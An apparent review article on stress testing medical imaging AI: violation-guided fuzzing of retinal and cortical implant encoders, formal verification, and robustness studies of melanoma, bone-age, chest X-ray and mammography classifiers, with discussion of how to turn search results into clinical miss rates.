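| Mimicry | Scores for all classes | To train the generative model | Yes | Training the model; up to 15,000 runs per boundary image | Images between two chosen classes |
| LATTE | Predicted class | To choose anchors | Yes | Training the model; later tests run in large batches | Many different changes of answer |
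| Mix-up boundary analysis | Predicted class | To pair the images | No | 60 runs per pair in the brain tumour test | A lean towards one class |

These methods don't need the network's weights (the numbers set during training), but some coverage measures and all gradient-based methods do. A manufacturer can use any of them. A hospital testing a commercial product usually sees only its scores or alerts, so it can't use TensorFuzz, DeepHunter or DeepEvolution in their original form.

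Methods that need a generative model have a further problem in medicine. The model has to learn from many images, but there may be few images of a rare disease or from a new scanner, so the images it generates are likely to be worst for the cases that most need testing.

### Fixed lists and formal proofs

The simplest alternative to a search is a fixed list of changes. A tester might apply the same 20 changes to 300 X-rays and run all 6,000 tests, whatever the early results show. The tester can then compare failure rates between products or between versions of one product. A search concentrates on weak spots, so it doesn't give comparable failure rates, but it can find a harmful combination of changes that nobody put on the list. Testers can use both, and add the changes that caused failures in a search to the fixed list for the next version.

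Formal verification tries to prove that no failure exists within a defined set of inputs. For an X-ray x with a known pneumothorax, the property might be:

For every image x′ in which no pixel differs from x by more than ε, s(x′) ≥ T

Here s(x′) is the classifier's score, T is the alert threshold and ε is the largest change allowed. Even if each pixel could take only two values, a 224 by 224 image would have 2 to the power of 50,176 versions, so no program could test them all. A verifier treats the network as a set of equations and inequalities, and works out whether any image within ε of the original could score below T. If it proves that none could, the classifier will flag all of those images. A search can disprove the property by finding a single violation, but it can't prove the property by finding none in a million tests.

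Odena and Goodfellow wrote in 2018 that Reluplex, an early verifier, needed too much computation for networks of practical size, though that judgement is now old. They also noted that Reluplex assumes exact arithmetic, whereas computers round their results, so the software could behave differently from the network in the proof.

A proof covers only the set of inputs that the tester defined. The property above allows small changes to each pixel, but rotating an X-ray by 4 degrees can change some pixels from black to white, so the rotated image may fall outside the set. The tester would need a separate proof for rotations, and new proofs for each additional patient's X-ray.

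## What does a search guided by violations show that performance figures do not?

The most detailed example so far comes from visual implants. In *Fuzzing the brain*, posted in December 2025 and revised in March 2026, Downing and colleagues tested stimulus encoders, neural networks that turn a camera image into instructions for electrodes on the retina or in the brain's visual cortex, so that a blind person sees a pattern of light. These encoders don't make diagnoses, but like diagnostic classifiers, they take an image and return numbers, and developers usually judge them by an average score on held-out images.

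The patients in the study were simulated, but researchers have begun to use models of this general kind with real people. One was used to design stimulation patterns for a blind participant with temporary electrodes in the visual cortex, according to UC Santa Barbara's *AI Brings Bionic Eye Research into Focus* (2026).

### Four limits on the electrodes

The retinal encoders control 225 electrodes and set the strength (amplitude), duration and frequency of each electrode's pulses. The cortical encoders control 60 electrodes and set only the amplitude. Downing and colleagues took the safety limits from device manuals, FDA documents and published studies, and consulted clinical experts.

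| Limit | V (positive means a violation) | Retinal limit | Cortical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each pulse must fit in the time available | 2 × duration in milliseconds − 1,000 / pulses per second | Depends on the pulse rate | Always met, because the timing is fixed |
| Charge at each electrode | Duration × amplitude − limit | 628 nanocoulombs | 20.4 nanocoulombs |
| Total current at any moment | Sum of all amplitudes − limit | 6 milliamps | 3.6 milliamps |
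| Electrodes active at once | Number active − limit | 100 | 30 |

A pulse has two halves, each lasting the stated duration. At 100 pulses per second, each pulse has 10 milliseconds. If each half lasts 6 milliseconds, the pulse needs 12 milliseconds, so V is 2 and no device could deliver it. Exceeding the charge limit is more directly dangerous because too much charge can damage the tissue around an electrode.

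Implants usually have safeguards that clip or drop unsafe pulses, so a violation by the encoder may not reach the patient. But the safeguards also hide the encoder's faults from its developers.

### Rewarding near misses

The search works much like DeepHunter, making ten randomly altered versions of each seed image it picks. Downing and colleagues say they weight the choice of seed by earlier violations, but their formula depends only on how often the search has used each seed. The guidance must therefore come from the coverage measure.

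Their best measure for the retinal encoders starts from the violation proportion, which is an output quantity divided by its limit. A charge of 500 nanocoulombs at a retinal electrode gives 0.80, which is safe, and 700 gives 1.11, a violation. The measure splits the range of possible proportions into K equal sections and counts how many the tests have reached:

VO-KMVP = sections reached / (K × (A + E × n))

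Here A is the number of limits on the whole pattern, E is the number of limits on each electrode, and n is the number of electrodes. With two limits of each type and 225 electrodes, there are 452 × K sections to reach.

For example, the charge at one electrode might be divided into four sections between 0 and 2. Three images that produce 200, 500 and 700 nanocoulombs reach the first three sections, so coverage is 0.75. An image that produces 720 is another violation, and the search saves it, but it adds no coverage and doesn't become a seed. An image that produces 1,000 reaches the fourth section, so it adds coverage and becomes a seed.

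The other leading measure splits the range of each output instead:

VO-KMOC = sections reached / (K × number of outputs)

The retinal encoders have 675 outputs, three for each electrode. The ranges come from running the encoder on a set of ordinary images beforehand. This measure does not depend on the safety limits, so any unfamiliar output scores well, whether or not it is safe.

### The strategy that found the most violations

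Downing and colleagues compared eleven coverage measures, five based on neurons and six of their own, with four simpler strategies. Each strategy ran for the same amount of time, so measures that were slow to compute got fewer tests. The results are averages over three simulated patients and six sets of seeds, half of them from the encoder's training images and half from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs.

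A search can find one failure and then produce thousands of near-copies, so the violations were also scored for diversity. One score is a determinant calculated from a list of features for each image, and it is close to zero when the lists are similar. For example, it is 1 for two images with features (1, 0) and (0, 1), but 0.01 for (1, 0) and (1, 0.1). A second score measures how much the violations vary across electrodes and in severity.

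The table shows an equally weighted average of the number of violations and their diversity, after rescaling both. The results come from reruns in which the researchers lowered one limit at a time by 10%, because some patients may tolerate less stimulation. The ranking was the same with the original limits.

| Strategy | Retinal encoders | Cortical encoders |
|---|---|---|
| VO-KMVP | 0.93 to 0.98 | 0.92 to 0.94 |
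| VO-KMOC | 0.81 to 0.83 | 0.93 to 1.01 |
| VO-KMVP, counting only sections above the limit | 0.58 to 0.62 | Not listed |
| Random images, with no seeds | 0.49 to 0.50 | Not listed |
| Keep every altered image as a seed | Not listed | 0.90 to 0.93 |
| Neuron coverage | 0.32 | 0.40 to 0.41 |

On the retinal encoders, VO-KMVP did much better than the version that ignored safe outputs, which suggests that near misses help the search reach violations. Neuron coverage did worse than random images. On the cortical encoders, however, keeping every altered image worked almost as well as the two leading measures, so coverage guidance added little.

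The comparison probably makes the new measures look somewhat better than they are. Downing and colleagues tuned them in pilot runs, based on the violations found, but took the settings for neuron coverage from earlier papers. Their second diversity score also depends on amplitudes and violation proportions, which the two leading measures are designed to spread out.

One of the simple strategies picked the seed with the most violations and kept making small changes to it. This local strategy found more violations than any other. On a scale where the other strategies fall between 0 and 1, it scored 1.60 for violations on the retinal encoders and 2.80 on the cortical ones. But its diversity scores were −0.78 and −0.94, so it mostly kept finding the same few failures.

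Downing and colleagues left the local strategy out of their charts as an outlier. Its two cortical scores average 0.93, about the same as the best strategies in the table. A high enough count can therefore produce a good average despite a lack of diversity, so testers should report count and diversity separately.

### Violations and validation loss

The researchers then ran the same VO-KMVP search on six retinal and three cortical encoders. The table lists the results with each encoder's validation loss, which is its average error on held-out images (lower is better). The paper shows most of the counts only in a bar chart, so the last column mainly gives the direction of the change.

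| Encoder | Main feature | Validation loss | Violations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-DSE | Original retinal encoder | 0.0500 | More than 500,000 |
| R-DSE-L | More training data; pulse duration affects amplitude | 0.0625 | Baseline for the next four |
| R-DSE-L, frequency penalty | Training discourages high pulse rates | 0.0537 | Fewer |
| R-DSE-L, both penalties | Training discourages high rates and long pulses | 0.0592 | Fewer overall, but more over the charge limit |
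| R-DSE-L, frequency clipping | Fixed cap on the pulse rate | 0.0628 | Largest drop in impossible pulses |
| R-DSE-L, duration penalty | Training discourages long pulses | 0.0703 | Fewer overall, but more over the current limit |
| C-Viseon | Original cortical encoder | 0.074 | Baseline for the next two |
| C-Viseon-CL | Training discourages activating neighbouring electrodes | 0.083 | Fewer with too many active electrodes |
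| C-Viseon-COA | Training assumes that neighbouring electrodes amplify each other | 0.088 | Fewer with too many active electrodes |

Validation loss and violations rank the encoders differently. The original retinal encoder had the lowest loss but by far the most violations, so a developer who chose by loss alone would have picked it. The paper marks that loss with an unexplained asterisk, however, so it may not be strictly comparable with the others. R-DSE-L and the version with clipping had almost the same loss, but clipping removed many of the impossible pulses.

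The frequency penalty improved both image quality and safety, so the two do not simply trade off. Among the five R-DSE-L encoders, those with a lower loss tended to break the current limit less often but the charge limit more often. Five encoders are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a single total of violations can hide changes in opposite directions.

The types of violation also differed between the retinal and cortical encoders. The search never found a retinal encoder activating more than 100 electrodes. The cortical encoders broke the charge and electrode limits more often than the retinal ones, but broke the limit on electric current less often. None of the changes to the cortical encoders removed every violation.

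The severity of the violations helps explain some of them. When C-Viseon broke the charge limit, the charge was usually at the encoder's built-in maximum of 21.76 nanocoulombs, about 7% above the safety limit. Lowering that maximum to 20.4 should remove all of these violations, though it might make the patterns of light less accurate. For the other two limits, large violations were rarer than small ones. Downing and colleagues labelled anything more than 30% over a limit "catastrophic", but they say the harm from each level of severity is unknown.

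### What carries over to diagnostic classifiers

Searches of PubMed and arXiv found no study that ran this kind of violation-guided fuzzing on a diagnostic classifier, though one may exist elsewhere. The closest work is on adversarial attacks, which alter an image to make a model fail. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) used a generative model to make realistic X-rays that greatly changed classifiers' predictions, although a clinical evaluation found the diagnosis unchanged in most of them. The study shows that a program can produce convincing failures, but it was designed to defeat the classifiers, not to identify the different ways they can violate a set of safety requirements.

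*CoRPA* (2025) changes the clinical concepts in a radiology report and generates an X-ray from the new report. Classifiers that resisted standard attacks tended to be much less robust to these images. Wu and colleagues cite a study by Goens and colleagues that applied metamorphic testing to breast cancer image classifiers.

Other parts of the method appear in separate papers. *Evaluating and Enhancing Segmentation Model Robustness with Metamorphic Testing* (2025) describes a genetic search over sequences of image changes for models that outline objects. The search adjusts how it selects candidates when they become too similar. For classifiers with known labels, *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* uses a fitness score that turns negative when the classifier gets an image wrong.

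Most of the search itself would carry over. It needs only images and outputs, so a hospital could run it on a commercial product that displays its scores. The violation proportion also has an equivalent. If an X-ray shows a known pneumothorax, the classifier's score s′ must reach the threshold T, so the tester can use:

Violation proportion = (1 − s′) / (1 − T)

With a threshold of 0.50, a score of 0.46 gives (1 − 0.46) / 0.50, or 1.08. VO-KMOC would need even less preparation. If a classifier scores 14 findings and each has ten sections, there are 140 sections to reach.

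Image classifiers have no electrodes, so the diversity of tests must be defined differently. In *Black-Box Multi-Robustness Testing for Neural Networks*, Downing and Bultan (2025) count the different kinds of confusion among ordinary image classes. If a classifier mistakes cats for dogs and rabbits for cats, the tests cover two kinds, however many images fail. A medical tester could count combinations of missed finding, type of image change and patient group.

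The physical limits for photographs do not apply to X-rays. Downing and colleagues could blur or distort a photograph as much as they liked and still trust the result, but an altered X-ray has to stay realistic and still show the disease. VO-KMVP could make this harder to ensure, because it rewards images that score further below the threshold, and erasing the disease is an easy way to lower the score.

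The severity scale used for electrodes, where doubling the charge has a physical meaning, doesn't apply to classifier scores either. Halving a score that is already below the alert threshold has no physical meaning, so the proportion by which a score falls below the threshold can guide a search but cannot measure harm.

### Why 400 violations in 10,000 tests are not a 4% error rate

None of 10,000 ordinary test images made the retinal encoder produce an impossible pulse, but the fuzzer found such pulses. By the rule of three, zero in 10,000 is still consistent with a rate of up to about 3 in 10,000 on similar images. The search showed that impossible pulses could happen, but it did not measure how often they would.

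The results of a search on a diagnostic classifier are easy to misread. Suppose a fuzzer starts with 200 chest X-rays, each from a different patient with a confirmed pneumothorax, and makes 10,000 altered versions. The classifier misses the pneumothorax in 400 of them, all made by rotating or lowering the contrast of just 12 of the original X-rays. That is 4% of the altered versions, but a hospital should not expect the classifier to miss 4% of its patients with a pneumothorax.

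The program chose which images to test, so the 4% depends on the program as well as the classifier. If the program ran another 1,000 tests on the 12 vulnerable X-rays and 600 of them failed, the figure would rise to 9% without any change in the classifier. Downing and colleagues' local strategy likewise found far more violations in the same encoders.

Programs that learn which image changes cause violations can raise the count further. *Adaptive Metamorphic Testing with Contextual Bandits* (2019) describes one that uses earlier results to choose the next change. On an image classifier, the violation rate varied with the change and was highest when the picture was turned upside down, so a tester who wanted a high count could test mostly upside-down images.

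The 400 violations also come from only 12 patients, so they are not independent. The tester could instead report that the search made the classifier fail on 12 of 200 X-rays, or 6%. This figure is more informative because near-copies don't inflate it, and some search programs already stop at the first failure for each starting image. But 6% is still the share of patients whose X-rays the program could alter until the classifier failed, and a longer search might find more.

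If a radiologist confirms that the 12 altered X-rays are realistic and still show the disease, the manufacturer has found a weakness worth fixing. Running the same search on two classifiers, with the same seeds and running time, can also show which is easier to break. The comparison is rough because each search follows its own path.

### Estimating a rate

To estimate a rate, the tester needs to know how often each condition occurs in the clinic and how often the classifier fails under it. The failure rates must come from randomly chosen patients, not from the images on which the search succeeded. The overall miss rate is then:

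Miss rate = sum over all conditions of (share of patients with the condition × miss rate under that condition)

In a made-up example, a tester follows up the search with 10,000 new tests, split equally between four conditions. This split heavily overrepresents rare conditions, so the tester weights each miss by the condition's share in the clinic divided by its share of the tests.

| Condition | Share of tests | Share in the clinic | Weight | Misses | Weighted misses |
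|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image | 25% | 94% | 3.76 | 125 | 470 |
| Tilted | 25% | 4% | 0.16 | 200 | 32 |
| Low contrast | 25% | 1.8% | 0.072 | 250 | 18 |
| Tilted and low contrast | 25% | 0.2% | 0.008 | 1,000 | 8 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | 1,575 | 528 |

Reweighting lowers the raw miss rate from 15.8% to 5.3%. The classifier misses 40% of cases when an X-ray is both tilted and low in contrast, but this combination is so rare that it adds less than 0.1 percentage points to the overall miss rate.

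An emergency department might get a very different result from the same tests. If 10% of its images are tilted, 5% have low contrast and another 5% have both problems, the miss rate is 7.3%, and images with both problems account for more than a quarter of the misses. A hospital therefore needs to measure how common these problems are in its own images, ideally those of patients with the disease, since very sick patients may be more likely to have an X-ray lying down.

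Hospitals can measure tilt and contrast in their stored images, as well as how a product responds to simulated problems. *Robustness Testing of Black-Box Models Against CT Degradation Through Test-Time Augmentation* (2024) describes a way to measure this response with a small set of local CT scans on which an expert has outlined the structures of interest. Hospitals can use the method to compare several products without knowing how they work.

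Reweighting the fuzzer's original 10,000 tests would be much harder. The tester would need to know how likely the fuzzer was to produce each image, and that probability changes as the fuzzer adds seeds and mutates them repeatedly. Downing and Bultan faced a simpler version of this problem when random changes pushed pixels beyond black or white. Discarding those images kept the sampling uniform but wasted many tests. Moving the pixels back to the limit found more faults but made the sampling non-uniform.

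Weights also cannot correct for conditions that nobody tested. If 3% of a hospital's X-rays come from a new type of scanner and the tests include none of them, the miss rate for those patients could be anything from 0% to 100%, which leaves the overall rate uncertain by three percentage points.

Even with good weights, if the 10,000 images come from 300 patients, the confidence interval has to reflect 300 patients. Since ordinary images account for 470 of the 528 weighted misses in the example, a plain random sample of patients would better estimate the overall miss rate. The extra tests are mainly useful for measuring the 40% miss rate in the rare combination, which a random sample of 300 patients would probably not include.

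## What have stress tests found in medical classifiers with good accuracy?

Most published stress tests of medical classifiers use a fixed list of changes, such as a few rotations, brightness levels or amounts of noise, rather than a search.

### Skin lesions that change diagnosis

The best-known example is the melanoma study by Young and colleagues, whose classifiers distinguished melanomas from ordinary moles about as well as dermatologists did. Rotating and flipping the photographs and changing their brightness and contrast led to wrong answers for 6.5% to 22% of the lesions, depending on the test set. On one set of teledermatology photographs, the answer changed for 16 of 101 lesions, but that count can include lesions the classifier got wrong on the original photograph and right on an altered one.

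The median change in the predicted probability of melanoma was only 0.014, so many of the affected lesions were probably already close to the threshold of 0.209. A lesion also counts as inconsistent if any one of the changes to the image alters the answer, so testing more changes would tend to give a higher percentage of inconsistent lesions.

The same study also compared the classifier's answers across unaltered photographs of the same lesion. Clinics often take several in one visit, from different angles or at different magnifications. The classifier gave inconsistent answers for 24 of the 79 teledermatology lesions with more than one photograph (30%), nearly double the rate for the artificial changes. The repeated photographs probably differed from each other by more than a rotation or a change in brightness.

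Young and colleagues also tested the classifier on two conditions absent from its training images, actinic keratosis and seborrheic keratosis. Its confidence that these were melanoma was about as high as for real melanomas. A version trained to reject uncertain cases rejected these images no more often than melanomas.

### The upside-down hand

Doctors estimate a child's bone age from an X-ray of the hand to check whether the skeleton is developing normally. In 2017 a model from the company 16 Bit won a bone-age contest run by the Radiological Society of North America. The model estimates bone age in months, and doctors can compare the estimate with the child's actual age to classify development as normal, delayed or advanced.

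Santomartino, Putman and colleagues stress-tested the model that won the RSNA Pediatric Bone Age Challenge. They published the test in Radiology: Artificial Intelligence in 2024 and summarise it in *16Bit Deep Learning Bone Age Model (RSNA Pediatric Bone Age Challenge winner)* (2025). They used 1,425 images from the contest and 1,202 from the Digital Hand Atlas, a collection that was new to the model. The average error did not differ significantly between the two sets of images, so the model passed external validation.

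The bone age model did much worse on altered images. *Stress-Testing Deep Learning Models*, a summary published in April 2024, reports that the team tried 21 changes, including rotations, flips, inverted pixels and lower resolution, and that 15 of them significantly changed the average error. The most extreme figures are in AuntMinnie's *New study questions reliability of bone age AI* (2022), a report from the conference where the team first presented the work. Turning the images upside down raised the average error from 6.9 to 45.2 months and made the children appear about three years younger on average. There were also 30% more errors large enough to change the diagnosis.

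At the conference, a representative of 16 Bit asked how often such changes occur in practice. Santomartino replied that some were extreme, but that rotated or oversaturated images were not uncommon and that milder changes also increased the errors. The upside-down hand is probably the least worrying failure, because software can easily detect and correct it. Errors caused by brightness or contrast are harder to spot. With more than 1,000 images, even a small increase in error can be statistically significant, so the count of 15 does not measure how many of the changes matter to patients.

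### Would training on the same changes solve the problem?

Developers often rotate, flip and brighten images during training so that a classifier learns to ignore these changes. One objection to these stress tests is that a classifier trained this way should pass them.

The melanoma classifiers had been trained on photographs altered in the same ways, but they still failed. Young and colleagues found this surprising. They suggest the reason may be that a photograph can be rotated by any angle, while training can include only some angles. They also averaged the classifier's scores over several altered copies of each photograph, but this did not improve the AUC. The AUC measures ranking, so it would not necessarily show whether averaging had made the answers more consistent.

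A result on bone age is more encouraging. In *Iterations on a Classic*, Horst, Erickson and Faghani (2024) trained a new model on 12,611 images from the 2017 contest, with random flips, rotations, shifts, changes in scale and brightness, and added noise. They applied the same kinds of random changes to 1,425 validation images. The average error was 5.6 months, compared with a published figure of 6.8 months for the contest winner.

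Training on altered images can therefore produce a model with a low average error on similar changes. But the comparison is between two different models, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the training. Horst and colleagues also used the same procedure to alter the training and validation images, and all the images came from the contest. An average error of 5.6 months could still include a few very large errors.

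The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Young and colleagues counted the lesions whose answer changed, while Horst and colleagues averaged the error over all images. If rotating 1,000 images makes ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, the accuracy stays the same even though 20 patients get a different answer.

*Machine learning vs. radiomics for discriminating atypical cartilaginous tumors from benign enchondromas* describes a test of a model that distinguishes these two types of cartilage tumour on MRI scans. The researchers made five versions of each test image, with added noise and rotations of up to 15 degrees. The model's average performance did not change significantly (p = 0.90), but this result does not show how many patients got a different answer.

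A better experiment would train the same network twice, once with altered images and once without, and count how many answers change in each case. It should also include some alterations that neither version was trained on. Stammel and colleagues warn that a test can overestimate robustness if it only repeats alterations used in training.

### Foundation models and a rare use of search

A foundation model is a large network that developers train once on many images and then adapt to different tasks. In medical imaging, it often serves as an encoder, which turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. A small classifier then uses the embedding to make a diagnosis, so a weakness in the encoder can affect every classifier built on it.

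Recent benchmarks mostly test these models on fixed lists of image changes. *CRS-Bench* (2026) uses blur, compression, lower contrast, noise and cropping, each at three strengths. Every encoder gets the same altered images, so the comparison is fair. *MedFM-Robust* (2026) has a longer and more realistic list, with 12 general changes and others specific to each type of imaging, such as the streaks that metal causes in CT scans. It covers models that outline structures or answer questions about images, rather than ordinary classifiers.

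*Cracks in Embeddings* (2026), a study of chest X-ray encoders, is one of the few medical stress tests to use a search. It combines a fixed list of noise, brightness and contrast changes with two search methods that need only the model's outputs. The first tries a small random change at each step and checks whether it moved the embedding further from the original image's embedding. The second starts with a change large enough to alter the model's answer, then looks for a smaller change that still alters it.

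These searches were designed as attacks, so they may find pixel patterns that no X-ray machine would produce. A large change in the embedding also does not necessarily lead to a wrong diagnosis.

Small changes to images can make even the best classifiers perform worse. The organisers of a 2026 contest for chest X-ray classifiers retested the entries on slightly altered versions of the test images. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026) reports that the best entry's mean average precision fell from 0.585 to 0.529. This metric is higher when a classifier ranks images with a finding above those without it. Most other entries also got worse.

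*The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) tested models that answer medical questions using both text and images. Models with similar leaderboard scores behaved differently when the testers removed or replaced an image or changed the format of a question.

### Faults planted in pneumonia classifiers

Altered images can also reveal mistakes in the code that trains a classifier. Rehman and Izurieta (2025), in *Testing convolutional neural network based deep learning systems*, cite earlier work in which faulty programs were almost as accurate as correct ones. Their own study used seven metamorphic relations to test two programs that train pneumonia classifiers on 5,216 chest X-rays. Under each relation, a certain change to all the images, including the training images, should make no significant difference to the results.

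Two runs of a correct program give slightly different classifiers. Many testers try to prevent this by fixing the random numbers used in training, but that method doesn't always work on the graphics processors developers use. Rehman and Izurieta instead trained each program 30 times on the original images and 30 times on the altered ones, then compared the two sets of outputs for each test image.

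For example, the first 30 classifiers might score an X-ray at about 0.74 on average and the other 30 at about 0.53. If this gap is larger than random variation would explain, the program has violated the relation. The team compared the two groups in four ways: by the most common answer, by how often each answer appeared, and by two statistical tests on the scores. The score tests usually caught more faults per relation, because a score can shift without changing the answer.

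The team planted 103 faults in the programs, but most crashed the program or were otherwise unusable, leaving seven for each program. The table shows how many of these faults each relation caught in at least one of the four comparisons.

| Change to all images | First program (of 7) | Second program (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Slight blur | 6 | 6 |
| Flip | 6 | 6 |
| Mirror | 6 | 6 |
| Small rectangle near the border | 6 | 6 |
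| Rotation by 180 degrees | 5 | 6 |
| Scattered dots | 6 | 5 |
| Slight sharpening | 6 | 4 |

Together, the relations caught six of the seven faults in each program. Mirroring an X-ray puts the heart on the wrong side, but it is a fair test here because the classifier's training data includes mirrored X-rays.

The remaining fault in each program produced classifiers that gave the same output for every image, so the programs satisfied all seven relations. An accuracy test would have exposed this fault easily, because 390 of the 624 test images showed pneumonia and a classifier that always gave the same answer would be right only 62.5% or 37.5% of the time. Metamorphic tests are therefore best used alongside accuracy tests.

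The 86% should also be reported with a false alarm rate. At the team's 5% significance level, a comparison of scores for 624 images would flag about 31 by chance, even if the program had no fault. Rehman and Izurieta checked that the changes did not significantly affect the correct programs' overall accuracy, but this check was looser than the one they applied to the faulty programs. The study also cannot show how a finished classifier would respond to a rotated X-ray, because the team retrained the classifiers on the altered images.

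### Weak groups among real X-rays

Two other methods look for groups of ordinary images on which a classifier does badly, without anyone having to name the groups first. They could help detect hidden stratification, where a classifier does well on average but badly on a subgroup.

Shu, Chiu and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Overconfident Failures in CXR Models via Augmentation-Sensitivity Risk Scoring*, used a chest X-ray encoder called RAD-DINO. They rotated each X-ray by 15 and 30 degrees in both directions and measured how far its embedding moved:

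Instability score = sum of the distances between the original embedding and the four rotated ones

Researchers used a separate set of images to choose cut-offs that divide X-rays into four groups, from most to least stable. They then used about 43,000 X-rays to test three kinds of classifier that detect an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs, pneumothorax and pleural effusion.

Sensitivity was 25 to 30 percentage points lower in the least stable group than in more stable ones, yet the AUC was higher. For example, the RAD-DINO classifier for pneumothorax had an AUC of 0.85 in the second most stable group and 0.89 in the least stable. This can happen if a classifier gives lower scores to everyone in a group. Diseased patients still rank above healthy ones, but more of them fall below the threshold. Lowering the threshold for that group could recover many of the missed cases.

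As a control, Shu and colleagues resampled the other groups to have the same share of diseased patients as the least stable group, and the gap remained. This control rules out very little, because sensitivity is calculated only from diseased patients and should not change with the number of healthy ones.

Patients in the least stable group were also 11 years younger on average than those in the most stable group, and more of them were Black or Hispanic. Shu and colleagues argue that demographics cannot fully explain the gap, but they did not compare patients of similar age. If younger patients tend to have milder disease, the instability score might partly be identifying those patients. The score could still help choose which X-rays a doctor should check.

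Halimi and colleagues group X-rays by their balance of coarse and fine detail. They use a Fourier transform to break each image into repeating patterns, from broad shading to fine texture, then average the strength of the patterns at each level of detail to get a profile of the image. Images whose profiles have a similar shape go in the same group. The grouping ignores overall brightness and does not use diagnoses or patient records.

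A control with matched random groups, repeated 50 times, showed that chance, group size and the share of diseased patients don't explain the larger differences in AUC between the study's groups. But this test pooled images from four collections, and the classifier's AUC already differed between hospitals. The groups may partly have separated the images by hospital, which the control would not detect.

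The team also examined groups of images within each collection. They merged all groups of fewer than ten images into one set of outliers, meaning images with unusual profiles. The table shows the AUC for three collections that the classifiers were not trained on.

| Finding | PadChest: all / outliers | MIMIC-CXR: all / outliers | NIH: all / outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung tissue (atelectasis) | 0.89 / 0.93 | 0.74 / 0.53 | 0.78 / 0.74 |
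| Consolidation | 0.85 / 0.78 | 0.77 / 0.58 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.92 / 0.96 | 0.79 / 0.66 | 0.84 / 0.65 |

The classifiers did worse on the outliers in seven of the nine comparisons, and in one they were barely better than chance. For pleural effusion in the NIH collection, splitting the images by age, sex or the direction of the X-ray beam would not have revealed the problem, because no such group had an AUC below 0.82. On new images from the collection used for training, the outliers were not markedly different from the rest.

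Each comparison uses images from one collection, so differences between collections cannot explain these results. But the team did not compare the outliers with random sets of the same size. If an outlier set contains only a few dozen images, its AUC could easily be off by 0.1 by chance. A hospital could use the method to choose images for closer review, but it would need more cases before concluding that the classifier fails on such images.

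### A mammography product under test

Most of the systems described so far were built for research, although the bone-age model later became a paid product. Outside researchers have run two relevant tests of Transpara, a commercial product for detecting breast cancer on mammograms, with different results.

*Multi-vendor robustness analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence system for breast cancer* (Riveira-Martin, Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2023) tested version 1.6.0 of the system on 17,777 screening examinations from one European institution. The AUC was 0.92 and did not differ significantly by scanner manufacturer, radiation dose, breast density, breast thickness or the woman's age.

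This is good evidence that the product ranks patients well under ordinary variations in image quality. But only 114 of the women had cancer, so the test could easily have missed a moderate difference. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in AUC between the two scanner manufacturers is −0.05 to 0.07.

The AUC also doesn't show that the product's scores differed significantly between scanner brands. On the ten-point scale, the median was 5.8 for Siemens scanners and 4.9 for Hologic ones. At the highest threshold, the product flagged 90.1% of the cancers on Siemens images and 81.8% of those on Hologic ones. The Hologic group had only 33 cancers, so the 95% interval for its figure is roughly 66% to 91%, and the gap could be due to chance.

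Alström, Bjerkén and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings*, tested version 2.1.0 on a phantom, an artificial breast that absorbs X-rays much like a real one. The phantom contained a mass that radiologists considered highly suspicious. The team took five images at every combination of four tube voltages, six exposure levels and three pairings of X-ray source and filter, or 360 images in all.

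Transpara found the mass in every image taken with automatic exposure and in more than 90% of those taken with manual settings. Its scores were lowest on the noisy images taken at very low exposures, which clinics do not use.

More worryingly, five images of the same phantom, taken under the same conditions at the normal clinical exposure, received scores from 33 to 56 on a scale of 1 to 100. The differences presumably came from random noise in the images. At half that exposure, the scores ranged from 36 to 63. Alström and colleagues write that the spread covered several of the risk categories that clinicians use.

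The test used a single view of one artificial breast with one mass. The product normally combines two views of each breast, which might make the overall result more stable. But a test on real patients could hardly have revealed this problem, because nobody would expose a woman to X-rays five times just to see whether the score changes. A classifier with this variation can also have a good AUC, because cancers can still score higher than healthy breasts on average across thousands of women, even when a woman whose score is near the threshold gets a different result from one exposure to the next.

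## Do failures on altered or generated images predict failures in clinics?

A failure on an altered image suggests that a classifier might fail in a clinic, but doesn't prove it. To test whether such failures predict real ones, researchers have to use altered images alone to predict how a classifier will perform on a new group of images, and then test it on real images from that group. Stammel and colleagues did this in May 2026 for changes in scanner and in patients' sex.

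### The same patient on another scanner

Their method uses a causal generative model. The developers first state which recorded facts affect how an image looks, in this case the scanner type and, for chest X-rays, the patient's recorded sex. The program then estimates how a patient's X-ray would have looked on a different scanner:

1. It infers a list of numbers that describes what is particular to this image, such as the shape of the patient's ribs and heart.
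2. It changes the recorded scanner type, for example from Philips to another manufacturer, IDC, and leaves the list of numbers alone.
3. It generates a new image from the same numbers and the new scanner type.

A counterfactual image is made by changing one named feature of an image while trying to keep the patient's anatomy and diagnosis the same. A search through latent space, by contrast, can change an image in any direction.

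The team tested pneumonia classifiers on PadChest, a Spanish collection of more than 160,000 chest X-rays. It trained nine classifiers only on Philips images and nine only on IDC images, using three network designs and three random seeds in each group. It then tested each classifier on ordinary images from its own scanner, counterfactual versions of those images, and real images from the other scanner. Because patients on the two scanners might differ in other ways, the team matched the real images from the other scanner to the original test set by age mix and share of pneumonia. For comparison, it also tested five simple image changes, such as more contrast or a slight blur.

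On average, the classifiers did worse on real images when they moved to Philips scanners and better when they moved to IDC scanners. The counterfactual images correctly predicted the direction of the change for all 18 classifiers. The predicted and real changes in average precision had a correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.30 for sharpening, the best of the simple image alterations.

The 0.93 is less impressive than it looks, because the results probably form two clumps, one for each scanner. Two clumps that are far apart produce a high correlation even if the method can't tell the classifiers within a clump apart. Stammel and colleagues also report Kendall's tau, which compares the classifiers two at a time:

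Tau = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

The 18 classifiers make 153 pairs, and 81 of these compare a classifier tested on Philips images with one tested on IDC images. If every classifier got worse on Philips images and better on IDC ones, the method put all 81 in the right order. Guessing the order of the other 72 at random would then give a tau of about 81/153, or 0.53. The actual tau was 0.49. So the counterfactual images showed which change of scanner would do harm, but apparently not which classifiers would handle that change best. A hospital needs the latter to choose between products for its own scanner.

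The method ranked classifiers better when the patients' sex changed. The correlation was lower, at 0.85, but tau was 0.70, higher than two clumps alone could produce. When scanner and sex changed together, the correlation was 0.95.

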